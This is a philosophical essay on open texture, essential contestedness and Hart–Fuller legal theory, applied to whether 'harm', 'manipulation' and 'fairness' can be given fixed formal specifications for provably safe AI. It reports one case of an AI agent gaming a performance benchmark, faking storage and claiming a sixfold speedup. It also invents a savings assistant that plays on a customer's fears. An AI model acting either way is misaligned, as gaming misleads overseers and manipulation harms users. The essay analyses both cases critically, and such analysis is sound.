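# Open Texture and Essential Contestedness: Can Harm, Manipulation and Fairness Be Given Fixed Formal Definitions?

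## Formal definitions and the ways a concept can resist them

Philosophers have offered open texture and essential contestedness as reasons why some words resist a fixed definition. A word has open texture if a new kind of case can always arise that its existing rules of use do not settle. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 and applied it to empirical words in general. W. B. Gallie coined the phrase "essentially contested" in 1956 for concepts whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with respectable arguments on each side. Democracy and art are standard examples.

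For most of their history, these ideas mattered mainly to philosophers and lawyers. They now matter to engineers too, because some researchers propose to make AI systems safe by proving theorems about those systems. A theorem that a system never harms anyone needs a mathematical definition of "harm", and the same goes for "manipulate" and "fair". Legislators also rely on the word "harm". The proposal for the EU's AI Act contained over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful", according to *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), which also presents philosophers' attempts to explain what harm is as a mess.

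### What a proof establishes

A formal specification is a statement, in a mathematical language, of what a system must or must not do. Verification is a proof that a mathematical model of the system satisfies that statement. Testing is weaker because it checks a specification against only finitely many inputs, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes, so a program can pass every test and fail on the next input. A proof covers every input the model allows, but it takes a lot of work. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), verification so far protects only a narrow set of high-stakes components, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptography.

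In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending the method to powerful AI in general. Hardware would run a program only if it came with a proof that it meets its specification. They argue that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible, and that a proof is easy to check even if it was hard to find. Humans would need to understand the specification and the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code, but not the proof itself.

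The specification therefore matters a great deal. Some specifications are easy to write, and Tegmark and Omohundro give the example that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They do not claim that "Don't harm humans" is easy to specify, but say that work on provable safety can start with cybersecurity and similar goals and leave the harder ones for later.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the parts that such a proof needs. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier certifies that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Getting from the certificate to the claim people care about takes some further steps. Call one complete course of events, with the system in operation, a run. The argument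 for safety is then a chain of inclusions:

```
runs that can occur in the world
   ⊆ runs that the model admits
   ⊆ runs that satisfy the specification
   ⊆ runs in which nobody is harmed
```

⊆ means that everything in the set before it is also in the set after it. If the whole chain holds, the system harms nobody. The verifier proves only the middle inclusion. The inclusion above it holds only if the model includes everything that can really happen, and the one below it holds only if satisfying the specification is enough to avoid harm. Rechecking or improving the proof doesn't help show that either of these holds.

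### Model and world, condition and concept

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model gap, which is the difference between the model and the world, from the requirement gap, which is the difference between the stated requirements and what people want. A proof that data survive a crash has a model gap if it assumes that a storage device writes to disk in a way the actual device does not. Engineers can sometimes quantify a model gap. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and n at 1,000, that lower bound is about 37%.

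The requirement gap is where a formal condition can differ from the concept it is meant to capture. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that has to sort a list. The specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. The benchmark in *claimcheck* also contains 182 deliberately mismatched pairs of an English requirement and a formal contract in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and all 182 pass verification.

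Automated search tends to find such omissions. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that was asked to speed up a data store. Nobody had specified that the store must keep the data its users put in it, so the agent regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them, and reported a sixfold gain.

These failures can be repaired because the concepts behind them are exact. "Sorted" means in increasing order and containing the same items as the input, so once the author adds the missing clause, the specification is complete. Krentsel and colleagues give an even clearer example, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If people only want it to output (x + y) mod 256 for every pair of inputs, the specification can state everything they want.

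Even with exact concepts, people and machines misjudge whether a specification is faithful to the requirement. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), an interview study, found that writing the specification was the bottleneck in some projects, although the more usual complaint is about completing the proof. Amster and colleagues asked a language model to compare requirements with formal statements. The average of its accuracy on faithful pairs and its accuracy on unfaithful pairs ranged from 79.6% to 84.0% across four formal languages. A method in which one model first translated the formal statement back into English, without seeing the requirement, raised this range to between 87.9% and 93.1%. The researchers could compute these scores because they had labels for which pairs matched, fixed mostly by proof or by construction, and no comparable labels exist for "harm".

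Work on formal guarantees often takes the concept as given. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) represents harm as a binary variable H and derives upper bounds on the probability that H equals 1, which a verifier can compare with an acceptable level of risk. How far these bounds also apply to harm itself depends on which states of the world someone decides to count as H = 1.

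One possible difficulty is length. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) reports a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code. But a definition that long is still a definition, and AI systems may become good at writing and checking long ones. The philosophical objection is that the concept itself may be indefinite. The chain above ends with "runs in which nobody is harmed", which treats those runs as a definite set. If the word "harm" does not pick out such a set, then for some runs there is no settled answer that a better specification could match. A perfect world model would not help, because the problem is entirely in how the formal condition relates to the concept of harm.

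### The savings assistant

The objection is easier to examine with an invented example, in which a bank runs a savings assistant that chats with customers and changes their monthly transfers when they agree. One customer is 45 and saves £150 a month. The assistant has learned from past conversations that she saves more after a mention of poverty in old age, so it repeatedly brings up heating bills, the cost of care and the size of the state pension. Every figure it gives her is accurate. Within a year she is saving £400 a month and will retire better off, but she sleeps badly and has given up an evening class she enjoyed. Customers who do not respond to mentions of poverty get a plain table of projections.

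The bank would like to prove that the assistant does not harm or manipulate the customer, and that it treats her fairly. A program can most directly guarantee its own messages and transfers. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) draws on the computer scientist Michael Jackson's distinction between a specification, which concerns behaviour where the machine meets the world, and a requirement, which concerns the intended effect in the world. The bank's requirement is about the customer's life. To write a specification that secures that requirement, somebody has to say which messages amount to harm, manipulation or unfairness, and at least four obstacles can get in the way.

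Ambiguity is the mildest way a concept can resist formal definition. An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings. "Manipulate" can mean to handle something skilfully or to influence a person by improper means, and the assistant manipulates the customer's account figures in the first sense every time it makes a projection. Ambiguity is resolved by specifying the intended meaning. Krentsel and colleagues mention an instruction to "prioritize VIP traffic" that a networking team and a billing team understand differently. Once the writer says which traffic was meant, the misunderstanding ends without anyone having to give up an opinion.

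Suppose next that the bank forbids "frequent" mentions of poverty. One mention a year is not frequent, and five in every conversation are. Competent speakers hesitate over some rates in between, even when they know the exact number of mentions. "Frequent" is therefore vague, meaning that it has borderline cases along some scale. Philosophers disagree about whether vague words have true boundaries, but the bank can draw a line without settling that, say at two mentions a month. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, because three might have worked equally well and a customer just over the line fares much like one just under it. The bank has to accept this to get a rule that a verifier can check.

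Open texture becomes apparent when a new kind of case arises. Suppose the customer installs a software agent to read the bank's messages for her. The savings assistant discovers that the same passages about poverty influence the agent, which raises her transfer to £600. She felt no fear, read nothing and formed no belief about old age. People learned the word "manipulate" from cases in which one person influences another, and we can't tell from those cases whether the assistant has manipulated her. Measuring the number or strength of the messages more finely would not settle the question either. Someone with the authority to rule on the new case has to do so once it has come up. The bank can then add a clause about software agents, but it will face the same problem when the next unforeseen case arises.

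People can contest a concept even when the case is neither borderline nor new. Suppose everyone judging the original story has the full transcripts, the bank statements and a diary of the customer's sleep. One adviser says the assistant did not harm her, because she is better off than she would have been without it. Another says it did, because the plain table would have got her most of the savings without the dread. A third thinks it manipulated her, whatever it did for her pension, because it worked on her fear rather than her judgement. On fairness, a manager may argue that every customer gets the presentation that works best for her, and a critic may reply that only the anxious ones get frightened. These people all understand the words and know the same facts, but each has a different conception, a worked-out interpretation of the shared concept. If the bank cannot wait for them to finish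 arguing, they can vote. The vote settles what the software will do, but it does not show that the losing side misunderstood "harm" or "fairness".

A single word can present several of these obstacles at once, and a remedy for one does little for the others. Setting a limit of two mentions a month does not resolve the disagreement with the adviser who objects to any use of fear. More data would not resolve it either, because data can supply missing information but cannot reconcile conflicting interpretations of the same information. Li (2026) makes this distinction in *Metis AI*, borrowing it from the organisational theorist Karl Weick.

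The literature still often conflates these obstacles. Li himself places norms that are "vague, evolving, or essentially contested" under normative open texture. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate, citing edge cases in which it is controversial whether someone has been harmed. That could be vagueness if people disagree about how large a loss must be to count as harm, and a threshold would help settle this. But they may equally disagree about whether loss is the right thing to measure, which is contestedness, and a threshold would not help with that.

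### Three verdicts on fixing a definition

Writers have reached three verdicts about choosing one formal definition and building a system around it. The strongest is that the task is impossible. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues from information theory that if harm is defined outside a system's own specifications, no specification of it can be complete, meaning that no formal condition could match the concept in every case.

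A different objection is that fixing a definition is undesirable, because the system would keep enforcing it after people's views of harm or fairness had changed. *The Specification Trap* (2025) criticizes closure, the practice of settling a specification and then leaving it fixed, without denying that values can be represented formally. Someone could accept that a definition is perfect now and still object to a system that nobody can amend later.

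The remaining verdict is that a fixed definition can be a workable approximation. The last inclusion in the chain runs in one direction only, so the specification may exclude any number of harmless runs, provided it admits no harmful ones. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss such "conservative" predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. The bank could forbid the assistant to mention old age at all. Customers would lose some useful warnings, but the bank would not have to decide when a warning about poverty becomes manipulation. It would still have to deal with flattery, false urgency and whatever else raises transfers. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a proxy which tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it when a system optimises against the proxy.

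The verdicts concern different questions, so more than one can be true. The ban on mentioning old age falls far short of defining manipulation, but the impossibility verdict implies no more than that, and the ban may still be worth having. It could also become undesirable if the bank lost the power to change it. The stronger forms of the verdicts do conflict. If new kinds of harm can always arise that no existing condition excludes, even a very wide condition may let some of them through, and the case for impossibility would count against the approximation as well as the exact definition.

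## Waismann's argument that empirical terms are never fully defined

The idea that a new kind of case can always arise comes from Waismann's *Verifiability*, a paper he read in July 1945 at a joint session of two British philosophical societies. It was reprinted in a 1968 collection of his essays. Waismann was replying to Donald MacKinnon about the theory of meaning. He called the idea *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. According to Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* (2023), William Kneale, another speaker, suggested "open texture" as the English translation.

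### The argument of "Verifiability"

Waismann belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists around Moritz Schlick. The Circle became known for verificationism, the view that the meaning of a sentence depends on how people could check it. Some philosophers went further and wanted to translate every statement about material objects into statements about sense experience, without losing any meaning. "There is a cat next door" would become a long statement about what a person would see, hear and feel on going next door. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, treats this programme as Waismann's target.

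Verificationists already knew that observation could never completely verify a sentence. As Rudolf Carnap, another member of the Circle, explained in *Testability and Meaning*, a sentence yields infinitely many predictions, so observation can only confirm it more and more. Waismann's problem was instead that speakers have no rule for deciding whether some possible test results count for or against the sentence.

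Waismann's example is a cat. Someone goes next door, sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The observer may have watched all of this and still not know whether to call it a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, because nobody who taught or learned the word "cat" ever had to deal with such an animal.

Waismann extends his argument from everyday words like "cat" to scientific terms like "gold". In his day, gold could be defined by its spectrum, the characteristic lines in the light it gives off. He asks us to suppose that a substance looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but emits a new sort of radiation. To the objection that such things do not happen, he replies that they might. People had defined gold in contrast to alloys and other metals, which was enough for their needs, but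 they had not defined it for every other possible case. Most empirical concepts, he says, are "not delimited in all possible directions".

Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the meaning of "There is a cat next door" is the method of verifying it, some set of observations must verify it conclusively.
2. For there to be such a set, the rules for "cat" must say, for every possible course of observation, whether the word applies.
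3. The rules cover only the directions in which people have needed to tell cats from other things.
4. Adding rules does not complete them, because every description of a thing is incomplete and a feature nobody mentioned may turn out to matter.
5. So no observations verify the sentence conclusively, although it plainly has a meaning.

Margalit concludes in *Open Texture* that complete verifiability cannot be an adequate criterion of meaningfulness. That conclusion matters less now, since Carnap had already settled for gradual confirmation. But steps 3 and 4 concern language in general and do not depend on whether verificationism is true.

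Step 4 needs the most support. Waismann compares a triangle with his own hand. The lengths of a triangle's three sides describe it completely, but however much he says about his hand's size, shape, colour, bones and tissue, there will always be more to say. Ogleznev notes that the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin made a similar point at about the same time. Languages have few and crude words for classifying things, and things have infinitely many features. Austin thought that if a goldfinch exploded or quoted Virginia Woolf, we would not know what to say, rather than say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

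But an incomplete description doesn't by itself make a definition incomplete. Someone can define "heavier than one kilogram" and declare every other feature of an object irrelevant. Ogleznev reports Kyle Wallace's suggestion that measurement terms of this sort are closed, and Waismann claimed open texture only for most empirical concepts. The argument works for words like "cat" because speakers have never declared the remaining features irrelevant and would let some of them count if they came up. Ogleznev argues that stipulating necessary and sufficient conditions for being a cat wouldn't remove the doubt, because the words in those conditions have open texture too.

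### Vagueness and open texture

Waismann gives "heap" and "pink" as examples of vague words, which people use in a fluctuating way. He says more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, illustrate the remedy with "tall", which people could agree to apply to a man if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres. They can set this rule now for every man who will ever live because they know that height is what matters. Nobody could have written the corresponding rule for gold in advance, because nobody knew it would need to cover a new kind of radiation.

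It is easy to overstate this. New rules do settle new cases: chemists can simply decide whether the radiating substance is gold. What they cannot do is settle all the cases at once. Compare two claims:

```
(A) For every definition, there is a possible case that it leaves open.
(B) There is a possible case that every definition leaves open.
```

Waismann's thesis is (A). It could be true even if a community resolved every puzzle it met, provided the community could keep amending its definitions. (B) would mean that some case cannot be settled by any ruling, and neither the cat example nor the gold example supports that.

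Waismann adds that open texture is "something like possibility of vagueness". Ogleznev defends the remark by pointing out that the possibility of error is not a type of error, so the possibility of vagueness need not be a type of vagueness. Ben-Yami (2025) rejects the remark in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*. He traces the idea to Wittgenstein and thinks Waismann's version is worse, partly because Waismann describes vagueness as fluctuating use and does not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge.

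Ben-Yami seems right about the radiating gold. It has everything people expected of gold plus something they did not expect, so it doesn't lie partway between gold and not-gold, as an orange-red patch might lie between orange and red. Vagueness and open texture still differ in practice, despite his criticism, because someone who wants to remove vagueness knows where to draw the line, but removing open texture requires a distinction that nobody has yet identified.

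### Undetermined application, or a change of context

Shapiro and Roberts offer a definition that doesn't mention verification. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P holds of *a*. This places the indeterminacy in the language rather than in anyone's knowledge, so even an observer who knew every fact about the gigantic cat could not determine whether "cat" applies to it. The definition thus answers part of Ben-Yami's complaint.

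They also explain that such cases arise because many words presuppose something about the world, and a word's open texture becomes evident when its presupposition fails. Their example, from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, is "mother". People could once assume that the woman who produced the ovum also carried the child, and they usually assumed that she would bring it up. Medical technology separated these roles, and it became fruitless to ask which woman was the real mother.

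Ogleznev puts more weight on context. A definition explains how people use a term in some setting and for some purpose, so it can be complete there and incomplete elsewhere. He also thinks a concept has open texture from the start, so the strange cat merely reveals a gap that we could have known about beforehand, without knowing where it was.

This reading is a little more encouraging for someone who wants to write a fixed definition, because a definition might work perfectly well if the setting never changed. It also makes open texture very common. Ogleznev's main example, taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is whether electric wheelchairs and Segways are vehicles, and he admits that these are not the barely imaginable cases Waismann had in mind. Shapiro and Roberts's definition is more useful for the question about harm, because it specifies exactly what would have to be undetermined.

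### Whether mathematics is closed

Waismann thought that mathematical concepts have no open texture. If he were right, people could hope to avoid open texture by replacing ordinary words with mathematical ones. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, argues that many mathematical concepts started out open and became closed later. Shapiro says that even "triangle" is doubtful in a curved space where it is unclear what counts as a straight line.

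His fullest example comes from Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which reconstructs the history of a theorem about polyhedra (solids with flat faces). According to the theorem, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One proof treats the solid as a hollow rubber surface. It removes a face, stretches the rest flat and divides it into triangles, then takes lines away without changing the total until a single triangle remains. That triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, which gives 1, and putting back the missing face gives 2.

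A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its interior has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, so vertices minus edges plus faces equals 4. Mathematicians had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity, but nothing they had said or done settled whether this figure was a polyhedron. Some dismissed such figures as monsters, others restricted the theorem to simpler solids, and others looked for a more general theorem that covered both kinds.

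"Computable" has a similar history. Suppose a function has no value for some inputs, and a program gives the right value when there is one and runs forever when there isn't. Modern textbooks count the function as computable. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that the program should register that there is no value. Shapiro thinks the concept people had in the 1930s left both positions open.

Later mathematicians gave such concepts rigorous definitions that at least appear to leave no open texture, so a community can sometimes close a concept. But mathematicians were free to replace the old notion with the new definition and to judge the definition by the theorems it led to. Shapiro follows Waismann in thinking that there is no sharp answer to whether the term kept its meaning. A company could close "harm" in this way and get a good mathematical predicate, but its customers would go on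 using the word in the old sense and would want to know whether satisfying the predicate protects them from harm in that sense.

Shapiro also describes cases where people have too many rules for a new case instead of too few. People once took "same size" to mean both that a part is smaller than the whole and that two collections are the same size if their members pair off one to one. These principles conflict for infinite collections. The even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers, yet each whole number pairs off with its double. Mathematicians kept the pairing principle and dropped the other, although Shapiro notes that a consistent theory of size can keep the part-whole principle instead.

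### The hidden nature of gold

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed an account of words like "gold" that seems to defeat Waismann's example. Philosophers call it externalism because it holds that what a word applies to depends partly on facts outside speakers' heads. People apply "gold" to samples and intend it to cover whatever has the same underlying nature as those samples. Chemists later discover that this nature is having 79 protons in the nucleus. On this account, the word's extension was fixed all along, even for cases nobody had foreseen.

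On this account, doubt about whether the radiating substance is gold reflects ignorance about the world rather than a gap in the language, and a laboratory test can settle it. If the substance's atoms have 79 protons, it is gold with a surprising property. Otherwise it is something else. Chemists treat a similar case this way. They call gold-198 gold, even though it is radioactive, because its atoms have 79 protons.

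Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this account, but they raise several doubts. The account applies only in worlds sufficiently like ours, where matter divides up in the same way. It is also not obvious what makes a word a name for a natural kind, or whose intentions determine that. Classification also depends on its purpose: a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Putnam himself granted that the importance of a property depends on people's interests.

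Despite these replies, gold remains a poor example for practical purposes, because the number of protons settles every case anyone is likely to meet, and people who care about gold mostly accept that test. The externalist objection therefore succeeds against Waismann's claim about gold, or at least reduces it to a claim about very distant possibilities. The objection is much weaker against "mother". Further study of ovum, womb and upbringing would not reveal which of the three women was the mother all along, because the word had never meant only one of these relations.

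### Cases that never happen

Another, more practical objection is that cats do not grow to a gigantic size, so a definition that fails only for gigantic cats is good enough. Shapiro and Roberts largely agree when it comes to ordinary communication. They call an expression precise if its extension is determinate in every conceivable situation, and clear if it is well enough defined in the situations where people really use it. Hardly any expressions outside rigorous mathematics are precise, but successful communication requires only clarity, so on this view bizarre thought experiments don't matter.

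That is a good answer for "cat", whose meaning people could have fixed in 1945 and seldom regretted. But strange cases do sometimes turn up, and a definition of "mother" from that year would have needed revision. Shapiro and Roberts also discuss "simultaneous", which Einstein showed to be relative to a frame of reference, although they think this goes beyond simple open texture because a new physical theory prompted the change. How much open texture matters in practice seems to depend on how fast the circumstances around a word change.

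The idea that clarity is enough also depends on speakers being available to repair a word's meaning when a new case arises. Shapiro and Roberts describe three such repairs. A community can decide the new case one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new terms, such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Speakers do this routinely and easily. A program that enforces a fixed definition cannot do it for them, so the definition has to work in whatever situations the program is used before somebody revises it.

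### From "cat" to "harm"

Waismann wrote about empirical concepts because, as Thornton explains, they were verificationism's strongest ground, so if conclusive verification failed there, it would be unlikely to succeed anywhere. "Harm" is only partly empirical. A doctor can check for a broken leg, but calling the break a harm also means judging it bad for the person. Thornton warns against extending Waismann's argument to other subjects just because the phrase "open texture" sounds general. To apply it to harm, one has to show that harm meets Shapiro and Roberts's definition, which requires a possible case that neither the use of the word nor the facts determine.

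The part of the argument about use applies easily to "harm". People learn the word from cases such as injuries, thefts and slanders, and they assume that the victim is a living person and that the damage is to her body, property, reputation or state of mind. These assumptions can fail, as those behind "mother" did.

Unlike samples of gold, a broken leg, a stolen wage and a slander share no hidden structure that a laboratory could find, so the answer that worked for gold is not available for harm. Someone who believes in objective moral facts might say that these facts determine what counts as harm, as protons determine what counts as gold, and that every new case has a true answer which people have yet to discover. If that is right, "harm" may have no open texture in the strict sense. This would hardly help an engineer, though. She can test a sample of metal for 79 protons, but there is no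 agreed test for moral facts, so she would still have to guess at them when writing a specification today.

Suppose a company defines harm by a list, so that an act harms a person if and only if it causes them bodily injury, financial loss or distress. A firm then uses old voicemails and videos to build a chatbot that imitates a dead man, without having asked him or his family, and strangers pay to talk to it. His daughter doesn't know about the chatbot, and she has suffered no injury, financial loss or distress.

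According to the list, the firm has harmed nobody. Any formal definition will give an answer, and the open texture appears when people ask whether that answer is correct. Some would say that the firm harmed the father, although he no longer exists. Others would say that it harmed the daughter without her knowledge, or that it behaved badly but harmed no one. Part of the difficulty, as with "same size", is that two principles conflict. Many people accept both that something can harm a person without her knowing and that an act which makes no difference to her life does not harm her. If the daughter found out, the list would record a harm if she were upset but not if she were delighted, so the verdict would depend on her reaction and ignore the missing permission.

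The company can settle the case by adding a fourth entry, "unauthorised imitation of a dead relative". Then a sales firm builds a private simulation of the daughter and rehearses its pitch on it ten thousand times before phoning her. She buys something she likes at the usual price. She is alive, so the new entry does not apply, and neither do the old ones. The company can decide whether the firm has harmed her and write a fifth entry, but that entry will not cover the next kind of case nobody foresaw.

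Two invented cases do not prove that the list could never be finished. That claim depends on the general argument, and new kinds of harm might become rare after the twentieth entry. The company could try to cover them in advance by adding "or anything relevantly similar", but somebody would then have to judge which similarities are relevant, and the list was supposed to replace that judgement. A general formula such as "leaves someone worse off" covers more cases than a list, but it can be no more precise than the words "worse off", and it is unclear whether a dead man can be worse off, or a woman whose copy a firm has used for practice.

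Each ruling also creates a problem for anyone relying on a proof. Suppose the company had proved that its system never causes anything on the three-entry list. The proof stays valid after the company adds the fourth entry, but it doesn't cover imitations of the dead. The company would need a new proof for the four-entry list, which it could produce only if its model had a variable for whose voice the system was imitating.

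## Hart and Fuller on applying legal rules to new cases

Legislators face the same difficulty as the company with its list of harms. They write a rule in general words, and others must later apply it to cases the legislators never considered. Hart gave the best-known account of how rules apply to such cases, and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller attacked it.

### Core and penumbra

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart calls the plain cases the rule's core and the debatable ones its penumbra. Rules need a core because people could not direct one another by general words unless they agreed on some standard instances. They also have a penumbra because nature and human invention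 keep producing things that have only some features of the standard instances.

Hart was arguing partly against the American legal realists of the 1930s, some of whom doubted that rules control what courts decide. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, says Hart thought many realists had concentrated on difficult appeals and so underestimated how often the law gives a clear answer. For example, if a driver taking his family to the park for a picnic in his pickup truck sees the sign banning vehicles and turns round, the matter never reaches court.

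Hart also rejected the opposite view, that judges reach their decisions by deduction alone. Suppose a law forbids taking a stolen vehicle across state lines, and a man takes a stolen aeroplane across them. If "vehicle" includes aeroplanes, it follows that he broke the law. But the judge cannot use logic alone to settle whether "vehicle" includes aeroplanes, so she has to decide that herself and take responsibility for it. A verifier likewise leaves people to decide which outcomes are harmful.

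Some legal rules may have hardly any core of clear cases. Schauer mentions custody decisions in the "best interests" of a child, and a Montana law, struck down by a court in 1998, that required drivers only to be "reasonable" and "prudent". Hart, however, thought that even very general standards have some indisputable examples at the extremes. "Harm" probably has such a core, since nobody would dispute that an unprovoked stabbing is harm.

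### Ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explains why legislators could not get rid of the penumbra by writing longer rules. Guidelines for interpreting a rule are themselves general rules whose words also need interpreting. Rule-makers also have two handicaps because, as Hart puts it, "we are men, not gods". He calls them relative ignorance of fact and relative indeterminacy of aim.

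Ignorance of fact means that nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. If the world had a finite number of features, and legislators knew every feature and every way they could combine, they could settle every case beforehand.

Indeterminacy of aim means that rule-makers have not decided what they want in cases they did not foresee. When the council banned vehicles, it had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and it decided that a quiet park mattered more than allowing them. Then a child arrives with an electric toy car. The council never considered whether to give up a little quiet for the pleasure of children, so a judge cannot discover what it decided. Somebody has to weigh the two interests now. That choice makes the aim of the rule more definite and also settles what "vehicle" means for the purposes of the rule.

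This matters more for a definition of harm than ignorance of fact does, because more research can reduce ignorance. Engineers could simulate a million situations before release, but they would still have to say which ones count as harm, and for many they would have no existing view to write down. The company whose list omitted chatbots that imitate the dead had no intention about them that better wording could have expressed or careful questioning could have uncovered. Such questioning could only have led its directors to form one.

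An engineer might reply that the directors should form their views in advance by working through imaginary cases. Hart can accept that this helps, since he thinks the indeterminacy of aim arises partly because people fail to anticipate cases. But he also holds that people can properly appreciate some issues only when a concrete case arises. This seems plausible for a technology nobody has lived with, but less plausible for small variations on familiar injuries.

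### Frozen meanings and Hart's alternatives

Hart uses "formalism" to mean hiding or minimising these later choices. One way to do this is to freeze the meaning of a rule. In his 1958 article, Hart describes a judge who picks out three features of an ordinary car: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. The judge then treats these as necessary and sufficient for being a vehicle in every context. This forces her to ban the electric toy car and admit bicycles, whatever the consequences for the park.

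Fixing the meaning of a rule's words provides certainty, because anyone can work out beforehand what the rule requires. The drawback, according to *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, is that the rule-maker settles future issues "in advance, but also in the dark". She will sometimes have to apply the rule to cases she would have excluded if she had left its wording less rigid. The extreme is what jurists call a "heaven of concepts", in which a word has the same meaning in every rule of the legal system. A company that used a single formal predicate for "harm" in its banking, medical and gaming products would come close to this.

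Hart thinks legislators should fix some rules in advance, because people need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and in some areas a fixed rule does little damage. A rule against killing works because very few circumstances outweigh the importance of protecting life, and lawmakers can state most of the exceptions, such as self-defence, fairly simply. A rule about which side of the road to drive on works because it hardly matters which side people choose as long as they all choose the same one.

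Where circumstances vary too much for this, legal systems postpone part of the decision. A legislature can require industries to charge a "fair rate" or provide a "safe system" of work, and leave an administrative body to specify what that standard requires in each industry. The body may first investigate the industry and hear arguments, and the legislature can hold back penalties until the body issues its regulations. Designers of AI specifications could delegate decisions in a similar way.

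The law of negligence instead uses a variable standard, which requires people to take due care not to injure others. Hart explains that the standard is meant to balance preventing substantial harm against sacrificing too much of what else people care about. Stopping to look and listen at a crossing is almost no burden, unless the driver is on the way to hospital with a man who is bleeding to death. Hart concludes that even the aim of protecting people from harm is indeterminate until actual cases arise. A drawback of such a standard is that a person may learn only afterwards, from a court, that she has violated it.

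Courts can also develop rules through precedent, the practice of treating earlier decisions as binding. A later court can narrow the rule it takes from an earlier case by finding a relevant difference between the two cases, or widen it by dropping a restriction that no statute or earlier case requires. Nobody can list all the relevant differences in advance. Even so, Hart says, English courts have used precedent to produce a vast number of rules as definite as any statute.

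These arrangements all need someone with the authority to make the later decision. Hart compares that person to the official scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but she has a duty to apply the scoring rule, and the players can see when she has misapplied it. If the score were whatever she chose, they would be playing a different game. An official body's rulings on new kinds of harm could likewise be final but mistaken.

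### Fuller's objection to the core

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, objects to Hart's treatment of the easy cases. He thinks people always rely on a rule's purpose when they apply it, even when they don't notice. The ban on vehicles might exist to keep the park quiet or to protect people out walking. A noisy car defeats both purposes, so nobody needs to ask which one the council had in mind. For Fuller, the case is easy because of the rule's purpose, not the ordinary meaning of "vehicle".

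Fuller separates the two explanations with a case where the rule's wording and its purpose diverge. Some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Fuller asks whether the truck belongs to the core or the penumbra, and he clearly thinks Hart has no good answer.

Fuller's other example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. An officer arrests two men under it. The first was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning, sitting upright and gently snoring. The second had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. A judge who went only by the word "sleep" would fine the first man and release the second. Fuller asks whether a judge who did the opposite would be unfaithful to the law.

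He also asks what "improvement" means in the unfinished sentence "All improvements must be promptly reported to ...". The word refers to patients if the sentence ends with "the head nurse" and to buildings if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority". Readers learn almost nothing from the word until they know what the rule is meant to achieve.

Fuller's objection would also apply to the bank's ban on mentioning old age. Suppose a customer asks the savings assistant when she can start drawing her pension. This is a familiar question, and the rule plainly forbids answering it, but the bank never wanted to stop the assistant from doing so.

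Schauer thinks Fuller chose a poor example and then explained it badly. A truck fixed to a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, and if it isn't, the rule's wording does not conflict with its purpose. The passenger is a better example, because he really was asleep. But the wording and purpose can conflict only because the words mean something apart from the purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought the ban on vehicles applied to them. Schauer agrees that meaning depends on use, but says it depends on how a whole community uses its words, since otherwise people could not understand sentences they had never heard before.

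A real case, *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), supports him. A man had killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. The New York court refused to let him inherit, but the majority and the dissent agreed that the words of the statute gave him the property, and disagreed only about whether to follow them.

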